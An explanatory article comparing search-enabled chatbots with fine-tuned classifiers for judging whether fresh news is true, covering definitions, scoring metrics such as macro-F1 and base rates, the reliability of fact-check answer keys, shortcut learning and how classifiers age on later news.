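# Chatbots with Web Search versus Fine-Tuned Classifiers for Judging Whether Fresh News Is True

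## Two kinds of system for judging news

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a statement is true. Professional fact-checkers, such as those at the American site PolitiFact, work by hand, and *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a single check can take them several hours or days. News spreads faster than that, so researchers have spent years trying to automate some of the work. Two kinds of system are now available. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers train on thousands of news items already marked true or false, and then leave unchanged. A chatbot with web search, such as ChatGPT or Claude, has had no special training for the task but can look things up before it answers.

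On 22 April 2024, a Facebook page called Love Style posted the headline "Elon Musk Fires Entire Cast of 'The View' After Acquiring ABC," according to the fact-checking site Snopes. "The View" is a daytime talk show on the American television network ABC. Musk had not bought the network, which belongs to the Walt Disney Company, and nobody had lost a job. The headline is one of 335 news items on which *A Comparative Study of Offline Models and Online LLMs* (Xu and Li, 2024) compares the two kinds of system.

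A classifier receives only those eleven words. It turns them into numbers and outputs the label that best fits the patterns in its training examples. If sensational headlines about celebrities were mostly false in those examples, it will probably output "fake", which is correct. But it would output the same label if Musk really had bought the network.

A chatbot with search can query a search engine, read the pages it returns and compare the headline with them. Here it would find Disney's website listing ABC among the company's businesses, no report of a sale in any reputable outlet and, from 25 April, Snopes's article on the story. A human checker works in much the same way. For PolitiFact's *No, Elon Musk hasn't acquired ABC and fired the cast*, Czopek (2024) searched Google, read the hosts' recent posts and contacted spokespeople for the show and for Disney, who did not reply. The article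 rated the story "False" because there was no evidence for it and a sale of ABC would have made headlines, as Disney's purchase of the network did in 1995. Few people publish denials of events that never happened, so a chatbot often has to make the same inference when its search finds no reports.

### What the terms mean

A claim is a single checkable statement, such as a headline or a quoted sentence, that somebody wants judged true or false. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as an example of a statement that can't be checked, because no one could collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" as one that is a matter of taste. Fresh news adds a complication because, as the survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) points out, nobody can tell whether evidence for a claim exists until somebody has searched for it. Programs that pick out claims for checking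 therefore tend not to consider whether evidence exists.

A verdict is the label that a system or a human checker gives to a claim. The simplest scheme has two labels, true and false. PolitiFact's scale includes "mostly true" and "half true", and many research datasets add a label for "not enough information", which is an abstention. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" when a system relies on evidence that nobody has vetted. This distinction matters for any system that reads the open web, because a chatbot can correctly report that the pages it found support a claim when the pages are wrong and the claim is false.

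A fact-check is an article in which professional checkers investigate a claim and publish a verdict. Most tests of automated systems use that verdict as the correct answer. Checkers choose claims that look important or suspicious, so these tests include little ordinary true news. For example, 280 of Xu and Li's 335 items were fake.

A large language model, or LLM, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then follow written instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Asking an LLM to judge a news item without giving it any labelled examples is called zero-shot use. Xu and Li used chatbots this way, telling each one that they would give it some news and asking whether the news was real or fake.

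A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model, usually far smaller than the one behind a chatbot, that has been trained further on labelled examples to do one narrow job. It can only output labels from a fixed set, without explanations or requests for more information, but it is cheap to run and always gives the same answer for the same text.

Both kinds of model have a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered their training. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that models may lack accurate information about anything later. Developers have shortened this gap. ChatGPT's information stopped at September 2021 until its browsing feature arrived two years later. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists cutoffs of 18 May and 1 June 2026 for current models, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all current Claude models. That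 still leaves half a year of news missing. The usual remedy is web search, in which the model sends queries and reads the returned pages along with the question. An LLM that can do this is a search-enabled model. Any model that cannot look things up when it answers is a static model.

A chatbot with search switched off is a static model, just as a classifier is. Xu and Li therefore grouped GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model without web access, with the classifiers they tested. The usual comparison is between a classifier and a search-enabled chatbot, which can read today's pages but is also a much larger model with far more general knowledge. If the chatbot does better, the reason could be search or size, and only a test that runs the same chatbot with and without search can separate the two.

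### Claims, articles and authorship

Research on "fake news detection" covers several tasks that need different systems. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, found that researchers had used three different names, including "fake news detection", for the single task of testing whether an article's body supports its headline. They avoided the phrase "fake news" because people applied it to things that had little to do with truth, including news organisations they opposed politically.

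Judging a whole article is harder to define than judging a short claim, because an article contains many claims, some of which may be true and others false. A system that works from evidence has to extract the claims and check each one. Many classifiers instead label the article as a whole, and Guo and colleagues point out that these labels sometimes record things other than truth, such as whether a piece is satire. A high score on articles may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system would judge a single headline.

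Whether a machine wrote a text is a different question from whether the text is true. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) notes that in a disaster, a person can post a false rumour and an AI system can accurately restate an official warning. Snopes ran the full article behind the Musk headline through three AI-detection tools and concluded that a machine had probably written it. But the story was false because Musk had not bought ABC, and it would have been just as false if a person had written it.

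Plenty of machine-written news is ordinary. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran about 186,000 articles from 1,528 American newspapers through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated, and weather stories had the highest scores of any topic. A filter that treated machine writing as false would therefore reject many weather forecasts. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims, so machine authorship is a reason to check an article, but it is not enough to judge the article false.

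Fake news detection has sometimes confused whether an article is true with whether a machine wrote it. Grover, a 2019 language model, came with what its makers called a "neural fake news detector". *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) explains that this was a fine-tuned classifier that predicted whether a machine had written an article. In the experiments of *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), classifiers built to detect falsehood disproportionately labelled truthful LLM-written articles as fake, probably because they had learned to use writing style as a shortcut.

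### A short history

The first automated systems, in the early 2010s, used features that researchers chose by hand, such as word counts, readability scores and emotional tone, and fed them to standard statistical classifiers. Larger labelled collections followed, among them LIAR (2017), with 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, and neural networks began to learn the features from the data. From about 2019 the usual method was to fine-tune BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, or one of its relatives. Evidence-based systems are nearly as old as style-based ones. In 2018 Thorne and Vlachos already distinguished systems that consult an outside source from systems that rely on "surface patterns" in the wording. Those early evidence-based systems needed their own training and often drew on a fixed source such as Wikipedia. ChatGPT and its rivals then let people ask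 for a verdict in plain language, at first without web access. Xu and Li recount that GPT-3.5 often did worse in this period than small fine-tuned models when researchers asked it directly whether news was fake. On 27 September 2023 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a version that could browse, and researchers soon began to build search into zero-shot systems. For example, *ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts the main people, places and organisations from a news item, searches for them, and passes the results to several LLMs, because a single model with an old cutoff tends to invent facts about recent events.

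### Three meanings of "real-time"

Papers on this subject often promise "real-time" detection, and the word can mean at least three things.

"Fresh" most often means that the news is newer than the model's training data, so freshness depends on the model as much as on the news. The Musk headline was new to GPT-3.5, whose training data ended around 2021. But it is more than two years older than the training cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, which is 30 April 2026 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and that model's training text may well include a debunking of the story. Many studies use "real-time" in this sense alone. Xu and Li apply it to items posted in 2023 and 2024, which they collected from the social network X and from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact. They tested chatbots released between May and July 2024. Some of the 2023 items may not have been new to those models, and any item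 taken from PolitiFact already had a verdict online that a search engine could find.

A stricter meaning of "fresh" is that no fact-check has been published yet. The Musk story was fresh in this sense for three days, from 22 April 2024, when Love Style posted the headline, to 25 April, when Snopes published its check. During those days a search-enabled model would have had to reason from the lack of any other coverage, but afterwards it could copy the answer. The headline reappeared in a post on 19 May, which PolitiFact rated on 28 May. Someone who saw the May post could reasonably have taken it for fresh news, although Snopes had checked the claim more than three weeks earlier. A test that goes by the date of the post would count it as new, even though it is far easier to judge than the same headline was on 22 April.

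In the strictest sense, news is fresh while the event is still unfolding and the facts, or what the public can know of them, change by the hour. Marina Adami encountered this problem on 29 September 2023, when she tested ChatGPT's two-day-old browsing feature for the Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT is now online*. After a school bus crashed on a British motorway, the BBC sent out an alert that two people had died. Fifty minutes later, ChatGPT's account of the crash mentioned no deaths, and they did not appear in its answers until two and a half hours after the alert. Anyone who asked in between whether people had died would have got a wrong answer, with a link to a genuine but outdated news report. A few days later, when the government announced cuts to a high-speed railway, ChatGPT had the news right within five minutes of the BBC's alert. The problem is general, though two informal trials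 of an early version are weak evidence of how fast today's chatbots are.

The right verdict on a claim can change as a story develops. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test around this, *LiveFact*, using 737 news events from November 2025 and 4,392 claims about them. For each event they collected the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day itself and three days after, and human reviewers decided what a careful person could conclude at each point. With the earliest evidence, the right answer was "ambiguous" for 3,698 of the claims. This fell to 1,598 by the day of the headline and 1,489 three days later, close to the 1,473 claims that were written to be ambiguous. Apart from those, nearly all the uncertainty cleared up by the day of the headline. Real rumours probably take longer to settle. An LLM wrote the test claims from the headlines and the collected coverage,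 so they concern matters that journalists had already reported, whereas no journalist would report an invented event such as Musk's purchase of ABC.

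## How the verdicts are scored

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which a system's verdict matches the answer key, usually a set of published fact-checks. Accuracy can mislead when most items have the same label, as in most tests of news.

In a hypothetical test of 100 news items, 80 fake and 20 real, a system correctly labels 72 of the fake items and 15 of the real ones.

| | System answers "fake" | System answers "real" | Total |
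|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Real items | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Its accuracy is 87 out of 100, or 0.87. Researchers define most of the other common measures for one label at a time:

- accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ all items
- precision for a label = items correctly given that label ÷ all items given that label
- recall for a label = items correctly given that label ÷ all items that truly have it
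- F1 for a label = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- macro-F1 = the F1 scores of all the labels added up ÷ the number of labels

Precision for the fake label is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of fake stories the system finds. F1 combines the two and lies closer to the lower one. For the fake label, precision is 72/77, or 0.935, and recall is 72/80, or 0.90, so F1 is 0.917. For the real label, precision is only 15/23, or 0.652, because the 23 stories judged real include eight fakes. Recall is 15/20, or 0.75, so F1 is 0.698. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.807.

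A system that answers "fake" every time would have an accuracy of 0.80 on the same items, only seven points lower, although it can't tell fake items from real ones. Its F1 would be 0.889 for the fake label and zero for the real label, which it never uses, so its macro-F1 would be 0.44. Macro-F1 separates the two systems far more clearly because it gives the 20 real items as much weight as the 80 fake ones.

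Some papers instead report weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its number of examples. The first system scores 0.873 on that measure, close to its accuracy. A paper that reports "F1" without naming the average therefore omits important information, particularly when the test is as unbalanced as Xu and Li's, where always answering "fake" would be 84% accurate.

### Base rates

The share of fake items among everything a system judges is the base rate. If a system catches a fraction r of the fakes and wrongly flags a fraction f of the real items, and b is the base rate, then the precision of its "fake" verdicts is

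r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

The invented system catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 25% of real items. On 1,000 items of which only 20 are fake, it would catch 18 fakes and wrongly flag 245 of the 980 real items. Only 18 of its 263 flags, about 7%, would be right, compared with 94% on the original test. Its accuracy would fall to 75%, while a system that called everything real would score 98%. Macro-F1 doesn't distinguish the two systems, since both would score 0.49. For half of its flags to be right, the invented system would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of real items.

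This calculation assumes that the error rates carry over from one set of news to another, and they may not. The real items in most tests are claims that looked dubious enough for somebody to check. Ordinary news is probably easier to recognise as real, so a system might wrongly flag less of it. Checking this requires a test with plenty of ordinary news. An audit that contains only false claims can't measure false alarms.

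### Two labels or six

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to rate claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Their main comparison uses 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2024.

| Label | Meaning, in short | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 639 |
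| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification | 910 |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | 907 |
| Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | 929 |
| False | Not accurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 821 |

Many researchers collapse such scales into two labels and must decide where "half true" goes. If they group it with the false claims, 75% of these claims are false. If they group it with the true ones, 60% are false. A system that always answered "false" would therefore score 15 points higher in accuracy under the first grouping.

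Reducing the scale to two labels also discards the distinctions that matter most for political claims. Politicians often say things that are accurate but misleading, and a two-label test can only record such statements as true or false. A model that judges a half-true claim sensibly may then be marked wrong because the tester counted "half true" as the other label.

On a six-label scale, every mismatch counts as a full error, however small. DeVerna's team gave GPT-4o Search, a search-enabled OpenAI model, summaries of PolitiFact's own articles with the verdicts included. It still identified only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, though it was always right when it used that label. It probably labeled most of the others "false", the only label it clearly overused. Those answers would have been correct on a two-label test.

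Accuracy on a two-label scale can't be compared with accuracy on a six-label scale, because random guessing gets half the answers right with two labels and a sixth with six. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Emma Hoes and others in which an early OpenAI model reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims with two labels. With six labels, the same model's accuracy ranged from 10% on "true" claims to 47% on "mostly true" ones. A researcher who has the individual six-label verdicts can collapse them to compute a two-label score, but can't recover six-label results from two-label ones.

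Accuracy and macro-F1 can also rank systems differently on the six-point scale. GPT-4o without search had an accuracy of 27% in DeVerna's test, below the 31% a system would get by always answering "false". But that system's macro-F1 would be 0.08, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could tell some of the labels apart, though 0.26 is still a poor score.

### When a system declines to answer

A chatbot may answer with a paragraph that has to be turned into a label before it can be scored. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used another LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort thousands of replies by Grok, the chatbot built into X, into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people sorted 100 of the replies as a check. They agreed with each other on 84% of the replies, and on 99% of those that both had sorted as either true or false, so the hard part is deciding whether a hedged reply amounts to a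 verdict.

A tester can count an abstention as an error, drop the item from the score, or make abstention a separate label that is sometimes the right answer. The choice can change which system scores best. The clearest case is *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind. The researchers collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had rated between 2007 and 2024, and gave them to five LLMs without web search. They told the models to answer "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if they could not reach one. They counted "true" and "mostly true" claims as true and everything else, including half-true claims, as false.

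GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.31%, but gave no verdict on 43.02% of the claims. Since it answered only 56.98% of them, the researchers must have excluded unanswered claims when computing its accuracy. If they did the same for every model, multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of claims it answered gives the share of all claims it got right.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on answered claims | Correct, as a share of all claims |
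|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o drops from first place to third, behind the older, cheaper GPT-3.5 and Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, the smallest model in the test. Which ranking is more useful depends on what happens to the unanswered claims. A newsroom that passes them to a human checker would care mostly about accuracy on the rest. A reader who wants an answer about one headline would care how often the model answers correctly. But counting abstentions as errors treats "I don't know" as no better than a confident wrong answer, and dropping them lets a system raise its score by skipping hard claims. A paper should report both the share of claims answered and the accuracy on those.

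GPT-4o's 73% may be less impressive than it looks. If the labels were distributed as in DeVerna's PolitiFact sample, collapsing them this way would make 75% of the claims false, and a program that always answered "false" would score higher than GPT-4o. The real mix in the 30 languages may well be different.

DeVerna's team gave the models "not enough information" as a seventh possible answer, which they typically used on fewer than 10% of claims. The team left it out of the macro-F1 average because no PolitiFact claim has that label. Each model is still scored on all 6,137 claims, so an abstention lowers recall just as a wrong label does.

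*LiveFact*, a test by Xu and colleagues, gives models more evidence as a story develops. "Ambiguous" is one of its three labels, and macro-F1 averages across all three. Each model is scored both on whether its answer matches what eventually proved true and on whether it matches what the evidence available at that point could support. The second score suits breaking news better because it gives credit for a well-judged abstention, but it has its own base-rate problem. With the earliest evidence, most claims can't yet be settled, so a system that always abstained would have an accuracy of 84%, though its macro-F1 would be only 0.30.

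### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Saju and colleagues found that static models were mostly more accurate on claims made after their training cutoff than on earlier ones, the opposite of what one would expect. GPT-3.5, whose cutoff was September 2021, had an accuracy of 66.05% on earlier claims and 79.75% on later ones. GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, went from 72.57% to 80.45%. The smaller LLaMA rose from 63.33% to 68.55%, and the larger one stayed at about 55%.

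They suggest several explanations. OpenAI may have added newer information to its models after the official cutoff. A claim that circulates after the cutoff may concern an older event. Or the models may judge claims by tone and plausibility, which would work as well on new claims as on old ones.

To test the second explanation, the researchers collected 3,033 more claims, dated from August 2024 to February 2025, and used GPT-4o to pick out those about events after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o answered only 917 of the 1,970 claims about new events. It was right on 83.5% of those it answered, or about 39% of all 1,970. On the other recent claims, it was right 81.7% of the time when it answered, so the age of the event doesn't explain the result.

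A change in the mix of verdicts that fact-checkers publish might explain a rise in GPT-3.5's accuracy on claims from after its training cutoff. Wack and Warren report that true verdicts fell from 13% of professional fact-checkers' output in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. If the newer claims in the multilingual test were also more often plainly false, they would have been easier for GPT-3.5, which made more mistakes on partly true claims than on false ones. Whatever the cause, a high score on claims about events that a model has never read about is weak evidence that it can check news.

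The paper's title refers to another of its findings, that all five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.83% on the facts and 78.79% on the opinions. But the researchers had GPT-3.5 sort the claims into the two groups, and it classed as an opinion the statement that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory. Some of the "opinions" are therefore ordinary false claims, perhaps of an easily recognised kind. The differences between languages are harder to dismiss. GPT-3.5's error rate was 12.5% in Dutch and 49.9% in Serbian, so a single overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it would do in any one language.

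### How reliable is the answer key?

True claims made up 16% of Xu and Li's test, and they are even scarcer in fact-checkers' output as a whole. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collects 118,112 fact-checks in English from 39 organisations. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the claims with a usable rating were true, or 11% counting "mostly true". Among the organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of true claims was 1.1%.

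The proportion of true claims varies a good deal between sites. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* that true and mostly true claims made up 28.65% of Snopes's articles and 10.95% of PolitiFact's between 2016 and August 2022. In DeVerna's sample, which goes back to 2007, they made up 25% of PolitiFact's, so even two tests built from the same site can have quite different base rates.

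The posts people ask chatbots about contain a different mix of true and false claims from a typical test set. Wack and Warren examined questions such as "is this true?" that X users put to Grok in January and February 2026. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true among those on which it gave a clear verdict. That figure depends on Grok's own judgement, though Perplexity, another chatbot with web search, agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones in a sample. If about half of such posts are true, about 77% of the invented system's "fake" verdicts would be correct, compared with 98% on a test in which 8% of the items were true.

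Converting published ratings to one set of labels also introduces errors. The 39 organisations word their verdicts in many ways, and some give no rating. Altuncu and colleagues sorted the common short verdicts into six categories by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks. They then trained a classifier to label the rest and corrected its least confident answers themselves. The classifier was right about 85% of the time in testing, so thousands of labels in the dataset are probably wrong.

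Fact-checkers sometimes disagree, too. Lee and colleagues used software to match 749 claims across Snopes and PolitiFact. The sites gave the same rating in 69.6% of the pairs and agreed on whether the claim was broadly real or fake in 74.2%. The researchers then read the 228 pairs with different ratings. In 98, the ratings differed because Snopes has finer categories, such as "miscaptioned". In 59, the sites had focused on different parts of the claim. Another 57 were different claims that the software had matched by mistake. Only one pair was a direct contradiction, over whether Ben Carson's remark that "anyone" guilty of voter fraud should lose citizenship referred only to immigrants.

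This is reassuring about the fact-checkers, but less so about tests, which use the published ratings unchanged. Even without the 57 mismatched pairs, the ratings agreed only 75% of the time. PolitiFact also sometimes cites Snopes, which would tend to raise the agreement between the two sites.

Fact-checkers who rate the same posts separately often disagree. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of posts that X users asked chatbots to check between February and September 2025, reports that human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%. A later analysis by Thomas Renault and colleagues, which Wack and Warren describe, used 188 posts and three hired professionals, who agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, so it differed from a professional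 about as often as another professional did. Small differences between two systems on such a test mean very little.

In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reporting, experts judged whether individual claims were factual. Their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of the disagreement seems to have come from how strictly they applied the standard. In more than 200 cases, an AI judge marked a claim false that experts had marked true. Senior fact-checkers reviewed these cases and found that the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of them. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

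For fresh news, the date of the fact-check also matters. Thirteen of the mismatches between Snopes and PolitiFact arose because one site published before the evidence was available. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as "unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it "false" three days later. A system that answered "not enough information" on 9 April would have matched Snopes, but a test that used PolitiFact's verdicts as its answer key would mark it wrong.

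## How a fine-tuned classifier judges news, and why it ages

A fine-tuned classifier turns a text into a probability for each label, using only the text. It follows the same steps for an eleven-word headline as for a long article.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname becomes several. An encoder, such as BERT or the closely related RoBERTa, then gives each token a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, each token's numbers change according to the tokens around it, so "fires" ends up with different numbers beside "cast" than beside "forest". The most widely used version of BERT has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the layers do. It accepts at most 512 tokens, so developers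 often have to shorten long articles.

The encoder sums up the whole text in a single vector, h, which in this version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. A final layer with its own weights, W and b, converts h into one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

With two labels, if the scores are s for fake and t for real, this means

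p(fake) = e^s ÷ (e^s + e^t).

If the Musk headline got scores of 2.0 for fake and 0.5 for real, the probabilities would be 0.82 and 0.18, and the classifier would output "fake".

To train the classifier, developers feed it labelled items and measure its error with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. In the Musk example, the loss would be 0.20 if the item's label was "fake" and 1.70 if it was "real". An algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It does this one small batch at a time, usually going through the whole training set several times. The developers then freeze the weights.

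Fine-tuning the encoder as well as the final layer can greatly improve a classifier. In *BharatGather* (2026), a test on claims about public events in India, BERT with a frozen encoder had a macro-F1 of 0.380 and correctly identified only ten of the false claims. Full fine-tuning raised its macro-F1 to 0.960, but part of the dataset is synthetic, so that score may not carry over to real rumours.

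The classifier uses no evidence about the event in this calculation. It has only the encoder's general knowledge from its original training text and the patterns in the labelled items. Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024) give an example of the result in *Fake News Detection*. Their fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) all rated "CDC confirms new treatment effective against flu" as real. All three switched to fake when the researchers deleted "CDC confirms", and also when they changed "new" to "nuw".

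Two larger models, Llama 2 and Mistral, labeled the headlines "real" every time, and the paper counts this as robustness. But one of the altered headlines was "CDC denies new treatment effective against flu", and the paper still treats "real" as the correct label. The models gave this headline the same label as its opposite, so they weren't checking whether either was true.

### What words alone can teach

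A classifier can often learn who published an article more easily than anything else from its wording. The ISOT corpus, a popular training set, pairs 21,417 true articles, all from the news agency Reuters, with 23,481 articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the word "Reuters" in 99% of the true articles and almost none of the fake ones. Deleting the word doesn't solve the problem. After Verma removed the agency's name and all duplicate articles, a simple model based on word counts still reached an F1 of 0.98 for the fake label. It reached 0.93 after the thousand most predictive words were removed as well.

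Words that pointed to true news included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in news agency reports. Words that pointed to fake news included "video" and "getty images", which come from web page layouts. Such a classifier would probably label a false story written in the style of a news agency as true, and might well label a true story from an amateur site as fake.

Mood, style and topic can mislead a classifier in the same way. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built skewed training sets in which, for example, most false items had a negative tone and most true items a positive one, then reversed the pairing in the test. They trained only a small network on top of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, the classifier's accuracy was 89.7% after training on a random sample and 31.0% after training on the skewed one. Accuracy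 that far below 50% means the classifier was treating tone as evidence of truth.

The effect varied a lot across datasets. Accuracy didn't change on a few, and it rose from 47.6% to 57.1% on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news. The Pheme result is close to a worst case, because real news rarely reverses a pattern so completely.

LLMs that had not been trained on the skewed data lost much less accuracy, because they had never learned the misleading cue. When Wan and colleagues had an LLM reword the items to create such cues, BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 17.3%. Llama 3, which judged the same items from instructions alone, fell only from 58.8% to 54.8%, though its accuracy was low to begin with.

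### Names that change sides

News poses its own problem because the same people and places keep appearing in different stories. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often names appeared in true and fake posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. For some names, the proportion of posts that were fake changed greatly from one period to the next.

| Name | Posts, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Posts, 2018 | Share fake |
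|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |

Only one of the 29 earlier posts about Trump was fake. A classifier trained on them would lower its loss by treating his name as a sign of truth, and in 2018 that rule would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. The link between a name and fake news changed, for Trump as for Messi, because people were inventing different stories.

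To address this, the researchers train two models together. One receives only the names in a post, and the other, an ordinary classifier, receives the full text. During training, the combined score is 80% from the text model and 20% from the names model. The names model captures whatever the names can predict by themselves, so the text model gains less from relying on them. The researchers then discard the names model and use the text model alone.

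The researchers trained on Weibo posts from 2010 to 2017 and tested on posts from 2018. The remedy raised ordinary BERT's macro-F1 from 0.760 to 0.771. On GossipCop, also split by date, it raised the score from 0.787 to 0.797. In a trial on ten months of data from 2021, with 40 real items for every fake one, it improved BERT's macro-F1 by 0.6%. These modest scores may still be slightly too high, because the items used to decide when to stop training also came from 2018.

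Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which detectors' performance fell by about 10% when they were tested on later news instead of a mix of dates. Their own remedy, which reduces the model's reliance on names, recovers about a tenth of that loss. Either names are a minor cause of ageing, or the text model still learns much from them.

### How the high scores came about

Fine-tuned classifiers have done very well, often beating larger models, on datasets whose training and test articles come from the same period. Raza and colleagues collected 10,000 political articles published between May and October 2023. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each one real or fake from its title and text, and eight people then reviewed the labels. The study used 80% of the articles for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 89.7% and BERT 85.2%. Mistral and Llama 2, two seven-billion-weight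 LLMs, reached 80.2% and 77.4% after fine-tuning on the same articles, but only 55.0% and 47.8% zero-shot.

In that experiment, task-specific training raised an LLM's score by 25 to 30 points, but a far smaller model still scored higher. The LLMs dated from 2023 and had no web access, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The labels began as GPT-4's judgment of how each text read, so a classifier could score well partly by learning to reproduce that judgment.

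The models ranked differently in a test by Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025), in *Fake News Detection and Classification*. They took 5,000 short articles, half of them fake, from the WELFake collection and split them at random into 3,200 for training, 800 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini both got 98.6% of the test articles right, while BERT got 97.5%, or 11 fewer articles.

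GPT-4o without fine-tuning got 12.3% right on a balanced test, where guessing would get 50%. Roumeliotis and colleagues take the low score as evidence that the model needs training for the task, but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that is wrong 88% of the time can tell real from fake and is swapping the labels. The paper describes the dataset's label 0 as real in one place and fake in another, and the prompt asked for 0 if the article was fake. If the data used 0 for real, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 88%, and most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from learning which number meant what.

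Scores near 99% are also partly due to the random split. When researchers shuffle a collection before dividing it, the test set contains the same publishers, events and names as the training set, and sometimes the same articles. Verma found that 19% of the test items in an ordinary random split of ISOT also appeared word for word in the training set. WELFake merges four older collections, one of them from Reuters, so it may well have similar faults.

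Verma also tested DistilBERT, fine-tuned on ISOT, and on a random split its F1 for the fake label was 0.999. When Verma trained it on some of the corpus's subject categories and tested it on others, its F1 fell to 0.26. A program that called everything fake would get 0.21, and that is more or less what DistilBERT was doing. Part of the fall came from the base rate, because only 12% of the new test articles were fake. With the original proportion restored, DistilBERT's F1 was still only 0.69, while the simple word-count model's was 0.94, so the more powerful model had learned the shortcut more thoroughly.

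A developer would have had no warning of that collapse. DistilBERT had just scored 0.9995 on the articles held back for tuning, because they came from the same categories as its training set.

Finally, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 short statements from LIAR, the PolitiFact collection. None of the three models matched the 56% accuracy of always answering "real". The ISOT articles average 415 words and the LIAR statements 18, so it's unclear how much of the failure is due to the change of source rather than the change in length.

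### How much is lost on later news

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024), the largest recent study of these effects, uses 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated from 2017 to 2022. The researchers labelled each article by its publisher's reliability, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They trained DeBERTa, with most of its weights frozen, on one part of the collection and tested it on articles that differed from the training articles in a single respect.

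Their main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The invented system in the scoring example, which is 87% accurate, would score 0.62.

| What differed in the test articles | Score on familiar articles | Score on unfamiliar articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Year | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
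| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Left-leaning publishers, none in training | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers, none in training | 0.56 | 0.19 |

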